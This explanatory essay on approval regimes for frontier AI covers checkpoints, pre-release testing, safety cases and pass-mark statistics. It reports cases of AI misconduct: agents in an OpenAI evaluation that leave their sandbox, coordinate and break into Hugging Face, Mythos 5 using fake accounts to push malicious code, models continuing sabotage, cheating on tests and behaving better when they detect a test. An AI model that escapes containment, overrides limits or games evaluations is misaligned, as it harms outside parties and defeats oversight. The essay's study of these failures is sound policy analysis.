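Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can produce a new version. The European Commission generally treats someone who modifies a model as responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

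The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes only about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about 50,000 times below the threshold. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour or abilities. The amount of computing used does not show whether such a change is harmless.

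An approval law could require the original developer to test the effects of foreseeable changes before publishing the model's parameters. This would put much of the burden on the only party that is easy to find. Testers would fine-tune the model, try to remove its safeguards and examine the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a milder version, in which developers document planned and foreseeable modifications.

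A foreign developer can avoid responsibility under the EU's rules by clearly stating that its model may not be used in the EU. A company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway becomes responsible, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

Product approval would still apply to a modified model that someone tried to sell to a hospital, but not to one that a person downloaded, stripped of its safeguards and used at home. That person is unlikely to apply for permission, so the regulator's best chance to prevent harm is before the developer publishes the model's parameters.

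## Deciding when permission is needed: before training, internal use or release

A model can cause harm while its developer is training it, testing it or using it in-house, but most proposals for an "FDA for AI" put the approval decision just before release.

### Why approval at release may come too late

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes the usual pattern. A company builds a system, evaluates it, and then either deploys it or sends it back for more work. This makes sense for cars, since a faulty brake line matters little to the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa thinks it fails for advanced AI for two reasons.

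His first premise is that nobody can yet reliably predict, by testing a finished system, how it will behave in use. The second is that an unsafe system can do serious harm before anyone deploys it. He argues that a system that learns to plan will often find it useful to gain access to things outside its task. Keeping it confined is hard, because it might exploit a weakness in its computer or persuade a member of staff to help. Escape may not even take much intelligence. In 1988 the Morris worm, which could not plan, reached an estimated 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers within a day. Finally, he argues that the harm could be immense and that product approval could not prevent it, because approval works by giving influence only to products that have passed, and this system would acquire influence for itself.

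Only the second premise is a reason for the regulator to step in sooner. If tests of finished models are unreliable, deciding earlier will not improve them, because the regulator would know even less about the model at that point.

Korzekwa finds it plausible that a good overall scheme would include product-safety rules, especially in the early years while governments are still learning. He proposes no scheme himself, but he wants any policy to recognise that the risk to the public begins during development. In 2023 he supported this claim mostly with reasoning and a few small examples, such as a game-playing program that exploited a bug to raise its score.

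### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much better evidence arrived in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and each other. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied private files.

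METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
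|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation in which agents are misusing the service, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline, and it restarts the evaluations two days later |
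| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face and then the public |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

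A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the model that did most of this, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a small number of staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Korzekwa was right about the timing of harm, although the damage was much less severe than the catastrophe he had in mind.

The models were also more dangerous during testing than they would have been after release, because OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI was also not using its software for monitoring models' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted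 the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The first warning signs appeared in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI later found in its records that agents had probed their surroundings for hidden files and weak points increasingly often during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. A regulator that received such measurements could have asked questions in May, though it might also have missed their importance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

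The evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI alone. Three researchers worked on METR's investigation and spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine and left out the earlier incidents in training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

### Four possible checkpoints

The older regimes also apply before a product is sold. The FDA can stop a drug's first human trial years before anyone applies to sell the drug, and California licenses a gas plant based on its plans. Accidents can happen early too, as when the Kleen Energy plant exploded before it opened. An AI law could likewise require notice or permission at any of four points.

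| Checkpoint | Evidence at that point | What the regulator could refuse | How evasion might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | The planned amount of computing, the dates and the place | Nothing, though it could penalise a developer that gave no notice | Records of chip sales and data centres |
| Approval of a training run | Forecasts of the model's abilities, results from earlier models, and security plans | The start of the run, or its continuation after a worrying result | The same records, plus usage reports and inspections |
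| Approval of use inside the company | Tests of the trained model and records of its training | All use by staff, or particular uses such as unattended AI research | Mainly whistleblowers and inspections |
| Approval of release | All of this, plus tests of the model with its safeguards and experience from internal use | Sale, public access or publication of the parameters | The release is public, but the developer may have swapped the model |

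Notifying regulators takes developers little effort, and the EU already requires it for models above its computing threshold. Notice gives officials time to prepare, and without it they would not know which training runs to inspect.

### Approving a training run

*Certified Safe* describes in detail how approval of a training run could work, borrowing mostly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ operations would apply for permission to train. Its application would describe the model, the schedule, the safety measures and data-centre security. It would also forecast, with margins of error, the test scores of versions of the model saved at several points during the run. A board of officials and independent experts would check the reasoning.

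Suppose the developer forecasts that the model will solve 20 to 30 percent of a set of hacking problems a third of the way through training, but it solves 45 percent. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts and probably tighten security, and the board could halt the run. This gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, since guessing too low risks a halt and guessing too high means paying for security they may not need.

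In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests introducing the permission requirement for large training runs in stages. At first, developers would only notify the government of a run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. Eventually they would need permission. Inspectors would also audit data centres, for example by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the test does not show the auditor what it is computing.

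Belfield puts approval of release last. *Certified Safe* allows for the opposite order, with a new regime first requiring approval for release and then for training once models become more attractive to thieves. After July 2026, starting with release looks like the worse choice because it leaves the period before release uncovered for longer.

Security is well suited to an early decision because officials can inspect it before the model exists, and because it matters as soon as training produces anything worth stealing. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the level of security that would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

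*Certified Safe* seems too optimistic about secret training. It rates this as a "shallow" problem, meaning one that governments can readily solve, because few data centres can handle such a run and the cost is hard to hide. But governments still have no independent technical way to detect an undeclared run. *Certified Safe* also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the abilities its threshold implied in 2024 would fall from more than $150 million that year to only $1 million by 2028. A regulator able to track a handful of giant projects could not track every $1 million project.

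### Approving use inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies will be the first users of their own most advanced systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies can use these systems to speed up AI research, so decisions that no outsider sees determine which models the public gets later, and how soon. Existing law may cover some of this internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that most of the legal texts it examined used "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use.

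Before internal use, the regulator has a trained model to examine, so it can make a much better informed decision than it could before training. *Certified Safe* treats internal use as a setting that needs its own approval, with requirements suited to that setting. For example, a model used only by trusted employees might need fewer tests for bias than one open to the public. Belfield's plan has no separate checkpoint for internal use, so once a training run had permission, the developer could use the resulting model in-house for as long as it liked.

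The regulator would base its approval on tests, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during tests. A law that exempted testing would not have covered the attack, and if the law required proof of safety before any testing, no developer could produce that proof.

The FDA decides whether to allow a drug's first human trial by reviewing the plan for the trial, without requiring proof that the drug is safe. An AI regulator could review plans for the most hazardous tests in the same way, asking how the developer will isolate the model, who will monitor it and who can stop the test. OpenAI has adopted rules that could serve as conditions for such permission. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Under these rules, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can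 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Enforcement is weakest for internal use. *Certified Safe* calls secret use a "deep" problem that needs much more work before approval can succeed. After an approved training run, a developer could copy the model and let its engineers use it without any sign visible from outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems but could get it only through that oversight.

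Employees may be the best source of information about violations. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told American regulators that the company's diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles. Legal protection and rewards would encourage AI workers to come forward, and *Certified Safe* notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays large sums to people who report financial fraud. But a secret AI project may have very few potential whistleblowers, given how few people at OpenAI used the model behind the July attack.

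A developer could evade approval at release by getting one model approved and selling a different one, or by submitting a model that appears less capable than it is until someone enters a password. *Certified Safe* suggests that regulators could use technical checks on the training data and computing to confirm that they have the right model, though it also describes this problem as unsolved.

### Forecasts, delay and trade secrets

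A regulator that approves a training run before it starts has to judge a model that does not yet exist. The model's particular skills are hard to forecast, and its behaviour is harder still. A forecast of test scores would hardly have revealed that OpenAI's agents would build a message board. It would help to repeat the tests during training, as both schemes propose, and to let the regulator halt a run it has already approved. The first decision could then depend mainly on security, monitoring and the developer's ability to stop the run. Officials can check these, though they do not establish that the future model will be safe.

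Delay is a more serious objection. *Certified Safe* counts it among the deep problems, since no company's lead in AI lasts more than about a year. To save time, it proposes that officials write the requirements for release while the model is in training, which takes months. It also expects reviews to get faster with practice, as they did at the FDA, where the median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Belfield adds that developers already assess risks before an expensive training run, so sharing the assessment should take little extra work.

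These replies depend on there being few applications, as Belfield predicted. But OpenAI began training several research models in May and June 2026 alone, and the one behind the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Requiring a permit for every run of that size could create a long queue. Certifying data centres in advance, as *Certified Safe* suggests, would remove one repeated step, and the regulator could reserve full review for runs that go well beyond what a developer has done before.

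Accidents cause delays too. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its newest models' training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. If a review had prevented the attack, it might have delayed the company less than the attack did.

Developers would also have to show the regulator their training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. *Certified Safe* replies that the FAA already handles expensive aircraft designs and that these are not regularly stolen. This is only partly reassuring, because a stolen aircraft design is of little use without a factory, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model. The regulator could reduce the danger by examining models on the developer's computers and keeping no copies.

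### Developers in other countries

An American law would not stop a developer abroad from training the same model without permission. If approval slowed only American companies, less careful foreign ones might overtake them. *Certified Safe* treats this risk as a matter of national security.

Belfield proposes controlling the supply of chips. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and many steps in their production have only one to three suppliers worldwide. A government could refuse large quantities of chips to domestic companies that did not accept oversight. Internationally, a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar exports of advanced chips to any country whose rules an international agency had not certified. Foreign developers would then have a reason to accept similar checkpoints.

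He concedes that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and that the case for them would weaken greatly if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power. China also makes its own AI chips. Control over chips could therefore slow a foreign developer that refused oversight, but it probably could not stop a determined government from backing that developer. The objection is weaker against permits for hazardous tests than against long reviews of every training run, because a developer can isolate and monitor its agents without losing much of its lead.

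## What tests before release can show about a general-purpose model

A regulator deciding whether to approve a finished model would rely mostly on test results, as the FDA does with drugs. Tests can already catch some bad models, as they did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but showing that a model is safe is much harder.

### An AI evaluation beside a clinical trial

| Part | Late-stage drug trial | Typical pre-release evaluation |
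|---|---|---|
| Sample | Patients with the disease named on the proposed label | Questions and tasks that testers wrote, or chose because earlier models failed them |
| Outcome | Deaths, heart attacks or another result that matters to patients | An answer or action, which another AI model often grades |
| Comparison | Patients who get a placebo or an existing treatment, chosen at random | Usually an earlier model given the same tasks |
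| Registration | The company notifies the FDA and fixes its main analysis beforehand | Rarely any |
| Who runs it | Doctors at several hospitals, whom the company pays | The developer, sometimes with a government institute or outside testers |

Drug trials and AI tests differ most in their samples. Patients in a drug trial roughly resemble the people who will take the drug, whereas AI testers pick hard or hostile prompts. Such prompts are good for finding faults, but they give a poor estimate of how often those faults will occur. A model that fails 20 percent of trick questions might fail in only one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations.

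The choice of sample can greatly change a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth that the scan had missed, then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which puts the rate for all four at about 1 in 120 million. Neither rate is much use for predicting failures in ordinary use, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, with an internet connection that should have been off.

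Test results can also be wrong because a grading model can miss a subtle lie, a problem that drug trials avoid when they count something fairly easy to identify, such as heart attacks. A test score is also closer to a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, than to the harm itself. For example, hacking exercises measure a model's skill at hacking rather than the damage it causes.

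AI testers have one large advantage over doctors running drug trials, because they can give two models identical tasks, repeat them thousands of times and change one fact at a time. Drug trials need large groups and random assignment because a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the multi-step cyberattack simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to the security company Airbus Protect (2026).

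One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. AISI found that models' measured abilities changed when it let them use more computing power during a test. It also found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so testers need to check successes too.

Tests of tendencies examine what a model will do when it has a chance to misbehave, which AISI considers a much harder scientific problem. In one set of tests, the institute checked whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. None did so unprompted. When the sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

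Tests of safeguards measure how well a model's protections resist attack, as in the American government's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's model with American ones. Even a good result holds only for the attacks the testers tried. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for generating attacks that work on many different requests, including against the best-defended systems. In October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

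### How far a clean result reaches

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
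|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A drug trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000. A side effect at that rate would still have harmed 20,000 of the 20 million Americans who took Vioxx. Tests of AI models can miss rare failures in the same way, but a popular chatbot can reach a billion uses within days, and one failure can hurt more than one person.

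Most of the 3,000 failures that a million clean tests cannot rule out might be harmless, such as a rude reply. The calculation matters more for rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a million tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure.

Testers can rule out rarer failures if they know which conversations are likely to produce them. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a dangerous subject and that all serious failures happen in those conversations. If a million tests drawn only from them produced no serious failures, that would put the failure rate in those conversations below 3 in a million and the overall rate below 3 in a billion. If some serious failures happen in other conversations, the overall estimate is too low.

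The formula also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions are not independent tests, and may give the tester little more information than the original 100 did.

### Why tests may not resemble real use

The most important assumption is that the tests represent the situations in which the model will be used after release. They become less representative as people find new uses for the model and connect it to new tools. A model that gave safe answers about a company's accounts may behave differently once it can transfer the company's money.

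A model's average failure rate in tests does not show how well it will withstand deliberate attackers. If one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, ordinary users will almost never hit on it, but an attacker can search for it with software and then post it online for others to copy. A regulator would therefore want to know how much time and skill it takes to find such a prompt.

The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. A drug cannot do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars did it in emissions tests, but engineers had to write software for that purpose, whereas a language model can learn during training to tell a test from real work without anyone intending it.

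### OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real conversations

Developers rarely check whether their tests predicted what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for OpenAI's models. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the tools it had used. After release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all.

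For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts were correct 54 percent of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour, little better than chance. The method's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

The researchers had also registered their hypotheses in advance, and one failed. For GPT-5.4, the new method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method was more useful where something had changed. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about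 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

A regulator or other outsider could use a version of this method to make a rough forecast without the company's records, at least for chatbots. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. They tested this only on OpenAI's models, and their ChatGPT data left out business customers and coding agents.

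The study also measured how easy the tests were to recognise. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 finished transcripts, it classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

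A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, and research from 2026 conflicts on how often it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study of open-weight models in which written reasoning about being tested had little effect on their answers. In another study it describes, such reasoning made the Kimi K2.5 model refuse more requests. The effect probably varies with the model and the test.

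Researchers can't rely on models to say when they have noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learned about evaluations in training may act more safely in them without mentioning that they are being tested. Some developers now compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison but cautions that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

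### The UK institute's study of an attack by Mythos 5

AISI had its own accident in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and some of its safeguards were off. It attacked a real, unrelated software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

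The institute then investigated why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether attacking would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

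This is a serious problem for a regulator using question-and-answer tests, which are much cheaper than watching a model work through a long task. Mythos 5 could have passed a test of whether it knew that the attack was wrong.

The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

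| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not go through with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
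| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In these exercises, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its working text, which may have lowered its rate, but the gap is still large. The two sets of tests put the models in different situations, and a model can behave well in one and badly in the other.

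Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the drop in attacks. AISI could not rule out that the models attacked less because they recognised the test.

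Suppose, for example, that a model attacks in 10 percent of situations where it detects no signs that its behaviour is being tested, and never where it detects them. If it detects such signs in 2 percent of tests, its measured attack rate is 9.8 percent. If its successor detects them in 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent, although the successor is just as dangerous in real use.

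Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the newest attacked most often. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could be hurt, which makes its 32 percent attack rate hard to interpret too. But Mythos 5 had also concluded, on poor evidence, that the real maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

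Bad test results are more informative than good ones. A regulator could reasonably refuse a model that attacks outsiders in 60 percent of exercises, but finding no attacks would be weaker grounds for approval, especially if the model had recognised the exercises as tests.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. AISI's exercise reached real people because it had a real internet connection, which the institute no longer provides as standard. A sealed environment is safer, but a model may more easily recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues had some success with a compromise in which another model imitated the responses of tools and websites. When that model had access to past tool results and the relevant computer code, a detector picked the real version only about half the time, no better than guessing.

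### Safety cases

When tests alone cannot show whether a model is safe enough, its developer could submit a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Belfield suggested for training runs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and who can use it, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports each argument. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

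Their sketch concerns a model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. Tests alone could never establish this, since the 3/*n* rule would require 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer instead argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one, and supports this with expert opinion on which abilities matter, tests for those abilities and a report from outside attackers. The argument expires once the model improves by more than a stated margin.

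This is a better use of tests than a bare list of scores, because the developer has to explain why a score should reassure anyone, and critics can challenge specific claims. *Lessons from External Review* challenged claims in a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. According to the company, a model would need both great skill at avoiding detection and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

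*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers who spent about a day a week on the case over three months. They found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, although nobody had hidden anything. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion they used to define severe harm.

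In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that AI researchers mostly treat a safety case as something to write once the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. A developer that starts writing at the end is likely to look for reasons to approve what it has built. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only justifies a decision already made.

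Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though most people who use them think they do. For AI, there is also no reliable way yet to show that a very capable model will not misuse its abilities, and a safety case can make clear that this evidence is missing but cannot replace it.

### One approval or continuous assessment

If tests before release are this limited, a regulator might do better to concentrate on what models do after release, as Stoica (2026) argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-founder of several AI companies, including Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and could benefit from a shift towards continuous evaluation.

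Stoica argues that the law should treat AI similarly to people, who are all capable of crime but are punished only for what they do. His reason is that a regulator certifying a model can't foresee every task, setting and tool it will be used with, including tools that don't exist yet. He wants independent, continuous assessment of how systems behave in real use, with heavier duties for systems that are more autonomous or affect more people.

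The comparison with people is limited because one person can rarely do as much damage as a flaw in a model that millions of people use, and because the threat of prison, which deters people, has no obvious equivalent for a model. Continuous assessment also relies on observing some harm or near-harm. Waiting for that is acceptable when the risk is bad tax advice, but not when it is help with a biological weapon. The assessment also comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already copied.

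But Stoica would still keep tests before release as a "baseline", much as drivers and doctors must qualify before they start and remain accountable afterwards. The disagreement is therefore about how much regulators should rely on the decision made before release.

Experience with Mythos Preview supports giving less weight to tests before release. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent, and found no coherent harmful goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring them and authorising them repeatedly.

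As with the phases of a drug trial, an AI regulator could first allow use by a few hundred employees, then by selected customers, and then by the public, and require new evidence at each step. OpenAI's study suggests that the regulator could usefully require the developer to register, before each step, how often it expects each kind of failure. The regulator would then compare the forecasts with what happened, and a developer whose forecasts were repeatedly far off would have to move more slowly. This would work best for failures common enough to count, so the regulator would still need separate tests for the rare and catastrophic ones before the first step.

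## Setting the pass mark

Even when a model tests well, a regulator will have some doubt about whether it is harmful and must decide how much doubt to accept. A stricter pass mark keeps out more harmful models but also blocks or delays more good ones.

### Two kinds of mistake

Statisticians would call approving a harmful product a Type I error, and refusing or delaying a good one a Type II error. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) give Vioxx as an example of a Type I error and the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, as an example of a Type II error. William Wardell, who described the drug lag, estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this plausible, but note that he used no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no attempt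 to repeat the estimate. They limited their own statistics to Type I errors, partly because wrongly refused drugs are hard to identify.

### A simple rule for approval

Let *B* be the benefit lost by refusing a good product, *H* the net loss from approving a harmful one, and *p* the probability that the product is harmful. Approval brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, and refusal brings zero. The regulator should therefore approve when (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pH*, which rearranges to:

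*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefit if it is good and do $9 billion of net damage if it is harmful. The pass mark is then a 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, chance of harm. If the model has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, approval has an expected gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or $0.5 billion. At 20 percent, approval has an expected loss of $1 billion.

If a harmful model would do $999 billion of damage, the pass mark falls to 0.1 percent. The same 5 percent chance of harm gives an expected loss of $49 billion.

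*B* includes only what people would lose if the regulator refused a model. If an equally good one is already on sale, they would lose little, so the regulator can be stricter.

### How much testing the rule requires

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to turn a pass mark into a number of tests. Suppose the regulator initially considers a model equally likely to be harmful or acceptable, and that a harmful model fails one test in 1,000 while an acceptable one fails one in 2,000. Each clean test multiplies the odds that the model is harmful by 0.999/0.9995, only slightly below 1. To lower those odds to 1:9, the regulator needs 4,392 clean tests.

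The table gives the number for other cases. Kaur calculated the middle column, and the same formula gives the other two. In every case, the acceptable model fails half as often as the harmful one.

| How often a harmful model fails | *H* = 9*B* | *H* = 100*B* | *H* = 999*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tests | 437 | 915 | 1,371 |
| 1 in 1,000 tests | 4,392 | 9,204 | 13,804 |
| 1 in 10,000 tests | 43,942 | 92,097 | 138,125 |

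From the first column to the last, the possible damage grows 111-fold, but the testing only about triples. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the testing by ten. Looking for rarer failures therefore adds much more testing than setting a stricter pass mark.

However, a regulator that required a model to pass all 13,804 tests would reject nearly every acceptable model. An acceptable model that fails once in 2,000 tests would fail about seven times in 13,804, and its chance of not failing at all is about 1 in 1,000. The regulator would do better to keep testing until the number of failures clearly fits either the acceptable rate or the unacceptable one, which would take about 45,000 tests on average for an acceptable model.

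Better tests can replace many ordinary ones. Kaur imagines expert attackers who succeed against 90 percent of harmful models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If an attack fails, the odds that the model is harmful fall ninefold. One failed attack is just enough to reach the pass mark when *H* is 9*B*, and four independent ones are enough when *H* is 999*B*. Kaur made up these success rates for illustration. To measure the rate for harmful models, testers would have to attack a model they already know to be dangerous, and developers almost never publish such results. A hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each count as only one independent attack.

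The regulator's starting opinion matters too. If it initially thought a model had a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and *H* was 9*B*, the rule would let it approve the model without any tests.

### Different pass marks for different diseases

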